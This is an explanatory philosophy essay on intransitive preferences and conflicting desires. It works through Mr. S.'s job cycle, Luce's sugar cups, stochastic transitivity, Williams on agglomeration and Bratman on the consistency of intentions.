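# Intransitive Preferences: Whether They Are Irrational, and What Cycles in the Choices of AI Models Mean

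## What are intransitive preferences?

An agent's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. They are intransitive if they break this rule in any case. Nearly every theory of rational choice in economics and philosophy assumes transitivity, and decision theorists usually treat a violation as a mark of irrationality. The violation they discuss most is the cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

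*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) gives a standard example. A department head offers Mr. S. a choice of three jobs: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500, or assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship, because the extra prestige matters more to him than $500. For the same reason, he prefers the associate professorship to the assistant professorship. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

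The case is puzzling because each comparison seems reasonable on its own. Yet whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another one that he could have had, so his preferences give him no way to choose. Davidson and colleagues conclude that his reasons, however good individually, could never justify the whole set, since a ranking is meant to serve as a basis for choice. They add that the department head could charge him for one swap after another, which is the basic idea behind the "money pump" argument. Edward recounts in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples* that the mathematician Leonard Savage felt much the same discomfort at finding his own preferences cyclic as at finding that he held contradictory beliefs.

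### Preference, indifference and gaps

The usual formal treatment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out, starts from one relation, weak preference. A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B. For any two options there are then these possibilities:

- Strict preference, A ≻ B: the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and does not rank B at least as high as A.
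- Indifference, A ~ B: the agent ranks each at least as high as the other.
- A preferential gap: the agent ranks neither at least as high as the other.

Preferences are complete if they have no gaps. Sometimes a gap closes once the agent has learned or thought more. Other gaps may never close, because the agent cannot weigh the considerations against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda.

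A gap is different from indifference, though in both cases the agent prefers neither option. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, distinguishes them by the effect of a small improvement to one option. If someone is indifferent between an apple and an orange, they will prefer the apple once a penny is added to it, whereas someone with a gap between the two may still have no preference.

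Transitivity is a separate condition for each relation:

- Weak preference: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Strict preference: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C.
- Indifference: if A ~ B and B ~ C, then A ~ C.

The condition on weak preference implies the other two. To see this for strict preference, suppose A ≻ B and B ≻ C. Then A ≽ C, by transitivity of weak preference. If C ≽ A also held, it would combine with A ≽ B to give C ≽ B, which contradicts B ≻ C. So A ≻ C.

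Gaps need not be transitive. The undecided fruit-eater has a gap between the apple and the orange, and another between the orange and the apple with a penny, but strictly prefers the apple with a penny to the apple alone. This breaks none of the three conditions, but an observer who recorded both gaps as indifference would wrongly find a failure of transitivity.

### Cycles and milder violations

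Preferences can violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Suppose Mr. S. compares the full professorship (A) with the assistant professorship (C) and finds that $1,000 exactly makes up for the difference in rank. Then A ≻ B and B ≻ C, but A ~ C. His strict preference is still intransitive, because transitivity would require A ≻ C. But he can still make a rational choice. Davidson and colleagues count a choice as rational if the agent prefers no other available option to it, and the full professorship meets that condition, whereas no job does in the full cycle.

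The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies "cyclic" to any loop with at least one strict preference, which would include this milder case. Its acyclicity condition, however, rules out only loops in which every step is strict. It is more useful to reserve "cycle" for those loops, because that distinguishes them from the milder case.

Intransitive indifference is a separate case. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected that utility theory wrongly assumes people can discriminate perfectly between levels of utility. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, quotes his example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Luce imagines 401 cups running from one cube to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The drinker is indifferent between any cup and its neighbour,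 but prefers the first cup to the last. A common retelling has 1,000 cups, the first without sugar and each later one with a single grain more than the one before.

Davidson and colleagues had already considered cases like this and did not accept them as exceptions. Someone who really thinks neighbouring cups are equal in value will swap the first for the second, the second for the third, and so on to the last, as a series of fair exchanges. That is hard to reconcile with thinking the first cup better than the last. On their view, anyone who values the first above the last must hold that some neighbouring pair differs in value, even if nobody can say which pair. The two positions are closer than they look, because "indifferent" can mean two things. Luce is plainly right that indifference need not be transitive if it means being unable to tell the difference, but the reply has much more force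 if it means judging the cups exactly equal in value.

Either way, Luce's drinker has no cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson gets a cycle by supposing that a similar drinker also cares about health. This drinker cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers less sugar because it is healthier. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because it is sweeter. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

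### When numbers can represent preferences

Economists often describe an agent by a utility function, u, which assigns each option a number. The function reproduces the agent's ranking if A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B). For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Suzuki credits Georg Cantor with a version of this theorem that also covers countably infinite sets.

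One direction is immediate, because real numbers are complete and transitive under "at least as large as", so any ranking they represent must be too. For the other direction, let u(A) be the number of options, including A, that the agent ranks no higher than A. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity every option counted in u(B) is also counted in u(A), so u(A) ≥ u(B). If A ≽ B fails, then B ≻ A by completeness, so u(B) includes every option counted in u(A) plus B itself, and u(B) > u(A). Therefore u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

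With a cycle, no assignment can work:

Preferring A to B and B to C requires the utilities u(A) > u(B) > u(C), so u(A) > u(C). Preferring C to A requires u(C) > u(A), which contradicts this.

The milder violation leads to the same kind of contradiction, because A ~ C would require u(A) = u(C). A utility function also cannot represent gaps, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other, so the numbers would always imply either a preference or indifference.

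Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved that a utility function with a threshold, δ, can represent preferences like those of Luce's coffee drinker on a finite set, with A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B) + δ. Suppose each extra hundredth of a cube lowers utility by 1, and the drinker notices only differences greater than 50. The drinker is then indifferent between cups 0 and 40, and between cups 40 and 80, but prefers cup 0 to cup 80. Indifference is intransitive even though the utilities lie on an ordinary scale. Strict preference stays transitive, because two differences that each exceed the threshold add up to one that does as well. A threshold of this kind therefore cannot produce a cycle, so a failure to notice small differences on a single scale is not enough to explain Mr. S.'s preferences.

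### What "preference" can mean

So far the word has covered at least three things, and they behave differently.

On the most behavioural reading, a preference is a disposition to choose. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice and dropping mental states altogether. Davidson and colleagues also favour dispositions, but lasting ones, and they count particular choices only as evidence for them. This is because Mr. S. has to make his three comparisons at three different times, and each could come from a momentary ranking that is transitive. If a preference were just a single act of choice, nobody could establish how a person ranks more than two options. If Mr. S. turned out to have changed his mind before the third comparison, Davidson and colleagues would reconsider their verdict on him.

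A preference may also be a judgement that one option is better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preferences as an agent's comparative evaluations, and distinguishes them from the claim that A is better than B regardless of what anyone thinks. A person's judgement can differ from their disposition to choose, as when a smoker thinks it better to refuse a cigarette but reliably accepts one.

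Finally, people say "I'd prefer the money" when they mean only that the money attracts them. The logician Georg Henrik von Wright called something close to this "extrinsic" preference, which Suzuki explains as ranking one thing above another in some explicit respect. "Desire" is a clearer word for this attraction. Mr. S. desires both prestige and money. He ranks the full professorship first and the assistant professorship last for prestige, and reverses that order for money. Both orders are transitive. The cycle appears only when he weighs prestige against money and ranks the jobs all things considered, which is what unqualified "preference" means in decision theory.

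Whether intransitive preferences are irrational may depend on whether "preferences" means desires, judgements or dispositions to choose. People often have conflicting desires, and these alone do not make their preferences intransitive. A cycle of judgements about what is better is a mistake if "better than" is transitive, as "longer than" is, but that premise needs an argument. If the cycle is in someone's dispositions to choose, critics are more likely to object to what happens to a person who acts on those dispositions.

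### Choices that vary

People don't always choose the same way when asked the same question. Someone asked twenty times to choose between A and B might pick A fourteen times and B six times. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky therefore proposed defining preference by choice probability, the share of repeated trials in which a person picks one option of a pair. If P(A,B) is the probability of choosing A over B, the person prefers A to B when P(A,B) is greater than one half.

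Transitivity then needs restating. The two best-known versions both apply when P(A,B) and P(B,C) are each at least one half, but one is much stronger than the other.

- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) is also at least one half.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) is at least as large as the larger of P(A,B) and P(B,C).

Choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, each more than half the time, is a majority cycle and violates the weak condition. The first row of the table is invented for contrast. The frogs come from a mating experiment in which females chose between recorded male calls, described in *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023). The two advisers are characters in a story from *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) about doctoral students who keep offering their advisers a choice of places to meet.

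| Chooser | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 60% | 80% | 85% | holds | holds |
| Female túngara frogs | 63% | 84% | 69% | holds | fails |
| Bob's adviser | 90% | 90% | 70% | holds | fails |
| Jim's adviser | 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | fails |

Failures of the strong condition are common and often harmless. He and Natenzon retell an example from Savage in which a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony, and picks each half the time. A shopkeeper then offers a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child always picks the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, so the strong condition requires the child always to pick it over the pony too. But the child may still sometimes pick the pony, because a bell does not settle the choice between a bicycle and a pony. As with the apple and the orange, some pairs are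 harder to compare than others, and a small improvement to one option does not make the comparison easier.

The same effect appears when the choice has a correct answer. In a 1969 experiment, which He and Natenzon also report, people had to pick the larger of two rectangles. They were right 85% of the time when the shapes were similar and 67% of the time when the shapes differed more, although the difference in area was the same. Statistical models in which the probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their scores, such as the Bradley–Terry model, cannot produce this effect. If A scores above B and B above C, the difference between A and C is the sum of the two smaller differences, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

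A majority cycle looks more serious, and Tversky held that inconsistency alone could not account for violations of the weak condition. Regenwetter and colleagues dispute that such a violation shows intransitive preferences. They give the example of Jim's adviser, who always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught and teaches in a different building on each of three days. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C from the first building; B, C, A from the second; and C, A, B from the third. Her ranking is transitive every day, but over the term she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three.

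## Is it incoherent to want to do something and also want not to do it?

Suppose Nora, who lives in Leeds, is offered a research job in Toronto. She wants to take it, because it is the work she trained for. She also wants not to take it, because her father is ill and lives two streets away. Most people have been in a position like this and would not call it irrational. But if Nora believed both that she would take the job and that she would not, at least one of her beliefs would be false, and she would need to revise them. Her desires are at fault in a similar way only if they share whatever is wrong with contradictory beliefs.

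Plato used conflicts of this sort in the *Republic* to argue that the soul has parts. His argument assumes that nobody can desire to do something and at the same time desire not to do it. Alasdair MacIntyre replied in 1966 that a person can have both desires but cannot satisfy both (quoted in Barry and Nally, *Two Kinds of Mental Conflict in Republic IV*). This seems right, but a critic could accept it and still say that a rational person would not have both desires.

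### Conflicting beliefs and conflicting desires

The philosopher Bernard Williams compares the two kinds of conflict in his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency", collected in *Problems of the Self*. He starts with beliefs, and says that two beliefs conflict if they are consistent with each other but become inconsistent when some true factual belief is added. For example, someone might believe that a certain person became a government minister in October 1964, and also that this person was a Conservative. These beliefs are logically consistent, but they conflict because no minister who took office that month was a Conservative.

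Most conflicts of desire arise because circumstances keep a person from satisfying both desires. Williams describes a thirsty, lazy man who is sitting comfortably away from his drinks. He may say that he wants to stay seated and wants to get up, which sounds contradictory, but he wants to get up only because the drinks are out of reach. If someone brought him one, he would have everything he wanted. Nora's case looks similar, because she could have the job and stay near her father if the Toronto laboratory let her work from Leeds.

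Williams then points out two differences. When a person discovers that two of their beliefs conflict, at least one tends to weaken. To believe something is to believe that it is true, so learning that two beliefs cannot both be true is already a step towards giving one up. Suppose Nora believes that the job starts in March and that it starts after her sister's wedding. If she learns that the wedding is in May, she will begin to doubt one of these beliefs. But learning that she cannot both take the job and stay near her father gives her no similar reason to want either less, because wanting something does not involve believing that one will get it.

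The other difference is that a desire can outlast a decision against it, whereas deciding that a belief is false means no longer holding it. (Williams allows that people sometimes say they can't help believing what they know to be untrue, but he thinks these cases are secondary and even peculiar.) If Nora stays in Leeds, she may look for similar work nearby, and if there is none, she may regret the job she turned down.

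People can also regret losing a belief. Williams's example is a father who finally has to abandon the belief that his son survived a shipwreck. We can explain his regret only if we add that he wanted the belief to be true, whereas the fact that Nora wanted the job is enough to explain hers.

These observations about how desires behave don't settle whether Nora's desires are reasonable, because people keep many attitudes that criticism should have led them to give up. Williams does show that the usual objection to conflicting beliefs, that one of them must be false, has no direct counterpart for desires.

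### Wanting each without wanting both

Nora wants to take the job and also wants not to take it, but it doesn't follow that she wants to both take it and not take it. If W stands for "Nora wants that" and a stands for "she takes the job", then W(a) and W(not-a) do not entail W(a and not-a). No conceivable event could satisfy that last desire, and nothing in Nora's situation suggests that she has it.

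Williams calls the step from "each" to "both" "agglomeration". It fails for wants even when doing both would involve no contradiction. In his example, Tom wants to marry Susan and wants to marry Joan, but he certainly does not want to marry both. Similarly, it may be prudent to do one thing and prudent to do another, but not prudent to do both.

Desires do not agglomerate, so Nora's two desires do not add up to a desire for something impossible. But this does not fully defend them. Someone who believes on some occasions that their savings are safe, and on others that they are not, may never put the two thoughts together and believe a contradiction, yet one of the beliefs is still false. The defence of conflicting desires therefore also needs the point about truth. A belief has failed if the world does not match it, but Nora's desire for the job has not failed in that sense if she stays at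 home.

Williams's main purpose was to make a parallel claim about moral obligation. Suppose that Nora has promised the Toronto team that she will come and, in a careless moment, has promised her father that she will stay. Let a be keeping her promise to the team and b be keeping her promise to her father. Two widely accepted principles then lead to a contradiction:

1. Nora ought to do a.
2. Nora ought to do b.
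3. Nora cannot do both a and b.
4. By agglomeration, 1 and 2 imply that she ought to do both a and b.
5. Since "ought" implies "can", 3 implies that it is not the case that she ought to do both a and b.

Many moral philosophers would reject 1 or 2 and conclude that one of the obligations never applied. Williams instead rejects the step to 4. Nobody who understands the situation thinks that Nora ought to do both. She ought to do each, and she can do each.

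Williams prefers this solution, again, because of regret. His example is Agamemnon, the Greek commander who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Even if Agamemnon was convinced that he had acted for the best, Williams thinks it would be glib to call him irrational for lying awake afterwards. If his obligation to his daughter had never really applied, it would be hard to understand what he had to regret morally. Williams claims only that agglomeration is not self-evident and that moral thought looks more realistic without it, not that he has disproved it. Queloz (2024), in *Moralism as a Dualism in Ethics and Politics*, explains that if both principles hold, a person who does what is morally best cannot incur any moral loss in doing so.

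Fives (2024), in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason*, objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons defeated. The objection somewhat weakens Williams's argument about obligation, in which he treats regret as a sign that the obligation still applied. It weakens his argument about desire much less, because there he needs to claim only that people do have such regrets and that their desires explain them.

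Another objection is that giving up agglomeration altogether blocks too many inferences that seem valid. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, uses an example from the philosopher John Horty. By law, Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist, so he ought not to fight. It seems clear that he ought therefore to perform alternative service, but standard logics of obligation reach that conclusion only by combining the two obligations. Beirlaen therefore allows agglomeration whenever the agent can fulfil both obligations. This allows the inference about Smith, who can fulfil both, and avoids the contradiction in Nora's case, because she cannot keep both promises.

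Beirlaen's rule seems better than outright rejection, but it works only if the conflict is stated in the right terms. Suppose we describe Nora's obligations as "she ought to go" and "she ought not to go". In standard systems, if she ought to go, then she ought to go or learn the trumpet, because going entails going or learning the trumpet. She can fulfil both this obligation and the obligation not to go by staying at home and learning the trumpet, so the rule combines them, and it follows that she ought to learn the trumpet. The same steps would prove that she ought to do anything compatible with staying. If we instead describe her obligations as keeping one promise and keeping the other, logic alone no longer yields this result, because only the facts prevent her from keeping both. Beirlaen and Williams both prefer to describe moral conflicts this way.

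Even the restricted rule is too strong for desires. Tom could marry both women in a country that permits it, but he still doesn't want to.

### When is a set of desires inconsistent?

In 1980 the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a definition of consistency for moral principles that fits Williams's approach. A set of principles is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in every circumstance that arises. "Keep your promises" and "look after your parents" are consistent by this definition, even though Nora cannot do both this year.

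Even a single principle can lead to a dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes the case of Sophie, whom a guard forces to choose which of her two children will live. If she refuses to choose, both will die. The principle that she should save her child requires her to save each of them. On Marcus's definition the principle is still consistent, because there are possible worlds in which nobody faces such a choice. So a dilemma doesn't prove that a person's principles are defective.

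The same test gives different answers depending on how we describe Nora's desires. If she wants satisfying work and her father's company, she has both in many possible worlds. But if she wants to take this job and also wants not to take it, no possible world satisfies both desires. Anyone who thinks inconsistent desires are irrational has to decide which description is correct.

Marino (2009), in *On essentially conflicting desires*, argues against the view that inconsistent desires are irrational or otherwise bad for the person who has them. When someone seems to want both a and not-a, a defender of that view can say that the person really wants some aspect of a and some aspect of not-a. Alternatively, the defender can accept that the person wants both and say that the desires are inappropriate.

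Marino first argues that desires are inconsistent if the person could not fulfil all of them, whatever their logical form. For example, if Nora wants to spend her whole life in Leeds and also wants to live on several continents, her desires do not have the form "a and not-a", but no change in her circumstances would let her fulfil both. Marino calls such conflicts "essential", in contrast to contingent conflicts, which depend on circumstances.

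She then argues that essential conflicts are common and no worse for a person than contingent ones. If Nora gives up the job because her father happens to be ill, she loses something she wanted, and the fact that he could have been healthy doesn't reduce her loss. If Nora gives up living on several continents to spend her life in Leeds, she also loses something she wanted.

It can be worth looking for a way around a contingent conflict, for example by asking the laboratory about remote work, but doing so is pointless when the conflict is essential. It is hard to see why this practical difference would make essential conflicts irrational. Anyone who says they are irrational needs to identify a harm that comes from the impossibility itself, beyond the ordinary disappointment of not getting everything one wants.

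### Does Nora really want both?

According to the redescription view, Nora doesn't, strictly speaking, both want to take the job and want not to take it. She wants the interesting work that comes with taking it and the time with her father that comes with not taking it, and these two desires are compatible.

Williams partly agrees with this view. He concedes that no imaginable change would satisfy both a desire to have something and a desire not to have it. But one can often imagine the thing without the features that put the person off, which would remove the second desire rather than satisfy it. Williams thinks the person would be no worse off for losing that desire. If Nora's father recovered, for example, she would no longer want to turn the job down. Williams thinks this approach doesn't work when the same features both attract and repel the person.

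The philosopher Frank Jackson developed the view further in 1985, and Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, set out his account. Jackson considers someone who would like wine with dinner but has logic exercises to mark afterwards, and decides to do without the wine. He reduces both apparent desires to rankings. The person ranks the evening with the marking above the evening with the wine, and also ranks the evening with the wine above the same evening without it. Now suppose that Nora has decided to stay. Her ranking, on this account, is:

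Staying in Leeds ≻ going to Toronto for the interesting work ≻ going to Toronto without the interesting work.

The first step is her preference for staying, and her "wanting the job" is only the second step. Both belong to one transitive ranking, so they don't conflict.

This account fits someone who has made up their mind but, as Feldman and Hazlett point out, it doesn't cover someone who hasn't. If Nora ranks neither option above the other, she has no preference for staying that could be one of her two desires. Jackson's account seems to require complete preferences, which people who are really torn may not have. Feldman and Hazlett accept that he may be right about his own example but see no reason to extend his account to every other case.

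The account also has trouble with the kind of ambivalence that Williams mentions. Nora may be drawn to Toronto because nobody there would depend on her, and dislike it for the same reason. A defender of the account could divide this feature in two and say that she wants the freedom and fears the loneliness. Some such division may always be possible. But unless it matches something in how Nora sees her choice, the only reason to insist on it is the assumption that she would be at fault for wanting both to go and not to go, which Marino rejects.

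Feldman and Hazlett defend inconsistent desires more directly. Their own example is the decision whether to have a child, but the argument applies equally well to Nora:

- It would be good for her to take the job (because of the work) and also bad (because of her father).
- If it would be bad to take the job, it would be good not to take it.
- It is fitting to desire whatever is good.
- So it is fitting for her to desire to take the job and also to desire not to take it.

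"Good" here means good in some respect. Taking the job cannot be both the best option and not the best option. A proposition is not true in some respects and false in others, so it is never correct to believe both a proposition and its negation. Feldman and Hazlett go further and say that if Nora wanted only to go, she would be missing what is good about staying.

Patricia Greenspan gave an older defence in 1980, arguing that a judgement has to take account of all the relevant reasons, whereas an emotion can be appropriate given only some of them. Feldman and Hazlett reply that this makes ambivalent people sound inattentive. Nora can keep both the work and her father in mind and still be torn.

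Their position is closer to the redescription view than it first appears, because both depend on respects. The two views differ on whether the respect is part of what Nora wants or part of why she wants it. Ordinary speech supports the second reading, since people say that they want to take a job because of the work. On either account, Nora's attitudes are not irrational. The redescription view counts against conflicting desires only if someone adds that any conflict it cannot redescribe must be irrational.

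### Frankfurt and Callard on being divided

Harry Frankfurt's criticism of ambivalence rests on the idea that people have desires about their own desires, and has little to do with logic. Swindell (2010) explains that, for Frankfurt, a desire becomes a person's will when they reflect on it, want to have it, and want it to move them to act. Ambivalence is a conflict that prevents a person from forming a will this way.

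A recovering addict may want drugs and also want not to take them. The addict need not be ambivalent in Frankfurt's sense, because they may side with the desire to stay clean and regard the other as alien. But Nora endorses both of her desires. On Frankfurt's view, there is then no single answer to what she really wants, and she would be better off if she became "wholehearted", meaning clear about which side she is on. He accepts that it is sometimes reasonable to be drawn in several directions, but says that ambivalence is "never desirable as such or for its own sake".

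Feldman and Hazlett reply that becoming wholehearted can be worse than staying ambivalent. Nora could tell herself that her reluctance to leave is only guilt her family instilled in her. She might well still feel it, and would now also feel alienated from part of herself. If she did stop caring about being near her father, she would have betrayed something she values. They also deny that ambivalence is especially uncomfortable or rare, since hardly anyone gets everything they want.

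These replies are convincing against the idea that Nora ought to get rid of one of her desires, but less so against a more modest version of Frankfurt's point. She has to give the laboratory an answer, and if she goes to Toronto and spends every week wondering whether to fly home, she may do badly both as a researcher and as a daughter. But to avoid this, she needs a firm intention, and intentions have to be more consistent with one another than desires do. She can intend to stay, and do so, while still wishing she could have gone.

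In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a deeper kind of division, which she calls intrinsic conflict. In an ordinary conflict, a person can weigh one desire against the other. In an intrinsic conflict, each desire belongs to a way of valuing things that makes the other look misguided. Staying seems timid to Nora when she thinks as an ambitious scientist, and leaving seems selfish when she thinks as a devoted daughter. She has no third point of view from which to weigh the two, and declaring herself on one side would not give her one. Callard thinks a person resolves such a conflict by gradually changing what they value, which may take years.

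This is a more serious difficulty than the one Marino discusses. Nora would be unable to fully appreciate both options at once, as well as unable to have both. That would explain why some people never form an all-things-considered preference, however long they deliberate. But it would not show that their preferences are contradictory, because they have no overall ranking of the options.

### Why a conflict is not a cycle

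Williams argues that someone with two conflicting obligations who asks "What ought I to do?" is asking for a decision. He is replying to the objection that any answer seems to deny one of the obligations, since the answer cannot be "both". One friend might tell Nora to keep her promise to her father, and another might tell her to forget about morality and go to the cinema. Both would be answering the same question, and neither would be saying that her promise to the laboratory did not count. Considering this objection helps to separate desires from preferences.

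A preference is an overall verdict on the options. Nora can want to go and want to stay at the same time, but she cannot strictly prefer going to staying and also strictly prefer staying to going. A cycle of strict preferences therefore requires at least three options.

Her conflict could have several outcomes. She might conclude that staying is better. She would then have a ranking, and her desire to go might survive as regret without changing it. She might think the matter through and be left with a preferential gap, which an extra £500 from the laboratory would not close. Or she might remain unsettled, inclined on Monday to go and on Tuesday to stay.

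Feldman and Hazlett define ambivalence as wanting both options while judging neither to be better, which covers both the gap and the wavering. Acting does not necessarily end ambivalence. Nora could toss a coin, go to Toronto and still be ambivalent when she arrived. Feldman and Hazlett argue that it can be reasonable to leave such a conflict unresolved if the options seem equally good, the values involved seem impossible to compare, the situation is too complicated to judge, or one option would change the person's values so much that they have no stable standard for judging it.

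She would need at least one more option to have cyclic preferences. Suppose she also has an offer from London, where the work is better than in Leeds but not as good as in Toronto. Her preferences would be cyclic if, all things considered, she preferred Toronto to London, London to Leeds, and Leeds to Toronto. Her desires for good work and for her father's company might lead her to these preferences, much as prestige and money led Mr. S. to his. But they might just as easily lead her to rank the three jobs in a consistent order, or not to rank them at all.

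If she had a gap between every pair of jobs and had to choose from each pair in turn, she might pick Toronto over London, London over Leeds, and Leeds over Toronto. An observer who took each pick for a preference would conclude that her preferences were cyclic, even though she ranked no job above another.

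## How does incoherence in practice differ from incoherence in belief?

Philosophers usually explain the difference between contradictory beliefs and conflicting desires in terms of truth. At least one of two contradictory beliefs must be false, and so mistaken, but a desire is not mistaken just because it goes unsatisfied.

In 1957, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the detective's record. Beliefs are like the record and desires are like the list. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit".

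This explanation is incomplete, because having a false belief is not in itself irrational. Nora might wrongly believe that the job starts in March because the laboratory's letter contained a misprint. Holding contradictory beliefs is irrational because her evidence cannot support both. If it makes a March start 70% likely, it makes any other start only 30% likely. Reasons for desires do not compete in this way. Her father's illness is a reason to stay in Leeds, but it doesn't make the research in Toronto any less interesting.

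### An argument that desires should be consistent

*Norms for pure desire* (Verdejo, 2020) challenges the view that no norms of rationality apply to desires as such. Verdejo calls this a broadly Humean consensus, after David Hume's claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. People who hold this view can still criticise a desire that rests on an irrational belief, or one that someone keeps while ignoring reasons they accept. They deny only that having one desire can, by itself, make it irrational to have another.

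Verdejo's main example is Theresa, who knows a lot about politics. She sincerely says she wants Britain to leave the European Union and also that she wants it to remain, and she can give convincing reasons for each. Her friends stop taking her seriously on the subject. Verdejo suggests they are responding to a real failure of rationality.

Verdejo argues that having an attitude requires some grasp of what its content implies. If someone wants a wall to be green but denies wanting it to be any colour, we would doubt that they understand "green" or really have the desire. He concludes that desire has principles of coherence that parallel those for belief, and he defends one of them, a principle of consistency.

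The example of the wall is persuasive, but it does not show that desires must be consistent. Nora finds her decision hard because she understands that going to Toronto excludes staying in Leeds. She would show a lack of understanding if she expected to do both. Theresa's friends probably take her to be telling them where she stands. If she said that she felt the pull of both sides, they would think of her as an undecided voter. Verdejo uses "desire" for a wide range of attitudes, from just above appetite to just below considered judgement, and his example seems persuasive because it involves an attitude near the upper end of that range.

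### Why intentions have to fit together

Suppose Nora could go to a concert on Friday evening or have dinner with a friend across town, but not both. She can reasonably want to do both, but she can't reasonably plan to do both if she knows they clash.

This contrast is central to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. He argues that an intention settles a question in a way that a desire does not. Once Nora intends to go to the concert, she stops deliberating about Friday, buys a ticket and tells her friend not to expect her. She then treats the concert as fixed when she makes other plans. If she also intended to go to dinner, she would have to prepare for both and waste one set of preparations, and her friend could not rely on what she said.

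Intentions have the same direction of fit as desires. If Nora intends to go to the concert and misses it, her intention was not false. But intentions do seem capable of being incoherent, so an attitude is not exempt from consistency requirements just because it cannot be true or false.

Bratman does not extend this requirement to every way of pursuing a goal. In a 1984 paper he imagines an ambidextrous person playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. The games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. Trying for both is still sensible, because it gives the player a better chance of hitting one. Bratman concludes that the player aims at each target without, strictly speaking, intending to hit it. Similarly, Nora could apply for two jobs knowing she could take only one, and she would go wrong only if she planned to take both.

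Practical and theoretical reasoning also differ when the reasons are tied, as Gilbert Harman pointed out. Suppose two buses would get Nora to the concert equally well. She can reasonably pick one arbitrarily, and it would be silly to miss the concert because she had no reason to prefer either. Her father, who is wondering which bus she will take, has no more evidence for one than for the other. He should suspend judgement rather than arbitrarily believe that she will take a particular one.

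When two beliefs contradict each other, the evidence fails to support at least one of them. But if the concert and the dinner were equally good ways to spend Friday, Nora would have sufficient reason to intend either one, and her only mistake would be intending both.

### Does the fault lie in her beliefs?

Some philosophers think that practical incoherence is really theoretical incoherence. As a review of Bratman's essay collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* explains, these "cognitivists" accept that there is a requirement of consistency, but say that it applies to the beliefs bound up with our goals and decisions. Harman, J. David Velleman and Kieran Setiya have all defended versions of this view. For Nora's Friday, the argument goes like this:

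1. Nora intends to go to the concert, so she believes that she will go.
2. She intends to go to dinner, so she believes that she will go to dinner.
3. She believes that she cannot do both.
4. Her beliefs are therefore inconsistent.

Cognitivists give a similar account of someone who intends an end but not the necessary means. Suppose Nora intends to go to a concert and believes she will get in only if she forms an intention to buy a ticket, but she never forms one. On Setiya's approach, because she intends to go, she believes that she will. If she doesn't also believe that she has or will have the intention to buy a ticket, she fails to believe something that plainly follows from her other beliefs.

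The bus example is awkward for cognitivists. If Nora's intention to catch the ten past six involves believing that she will catch it, she seems to have formed a belief without evidence, which her father may not do. Velleman answers that an intention is a belief that tends to make itself true. Nora's expectation that she will catch the bus leads her to catch it, and she knows that it has this effect. Her father's guess would have no such effect. This is a good answer to the problem of ties, though it depends on a controversial theory of intention.

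Bratman has two main objections to cognitivism. The first is that people can intend to do something without believing that they will. He imagines intending to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that, once on his bicycle, he may ride straight home without thinking. If he intends to stop but isn't confident that he will, step 1 of the argument fails. Yet it would still be incoherent for him to plan to stop at the shop and also plan to ride straight home. A cognitivist could reply that intending requires only the belief that one might succeed. But "I might stop" and "I might ride straight home" are consistent, so this weaker view doesn't explain why the two plans are incoherent.

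The second objection is that people can be mistaken about their own intentions. Suppose Nora wrongly thinks she has already decided to buy the ticket, perhaps because she confuses this concert with last month's. She believes she will go, that going depends on her intending to buy a ticket, and that she intends to buy one. These beliefs are coherent, although the last one is false. But she still intends to go without intending to buy the ticket she needs.

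Cognitivism also seems to imply the wrong way to fix clashing plans. If the only problem with Nora's two plans for Friday were in her beliefs, she could solve it by becoming less sure that she would carry out either plan. Her plans would still clash after she had made her beliefs consistent.

*Radical Cognitivism about Practical Reason* presents a much stronger view, on which every motivational state, including desire, is a kind of belief, and every practical norm is a kind of epistemic norm. If that's right, the usual contrast between desire and belief is less sharp. But it still wouldn't follow that Nora's desires are inconsistent, because that would depend on what she believed in having them. If one desire is the belief that going would be good for her work, and the other is the belief that staying would be good for her father, both can be true.

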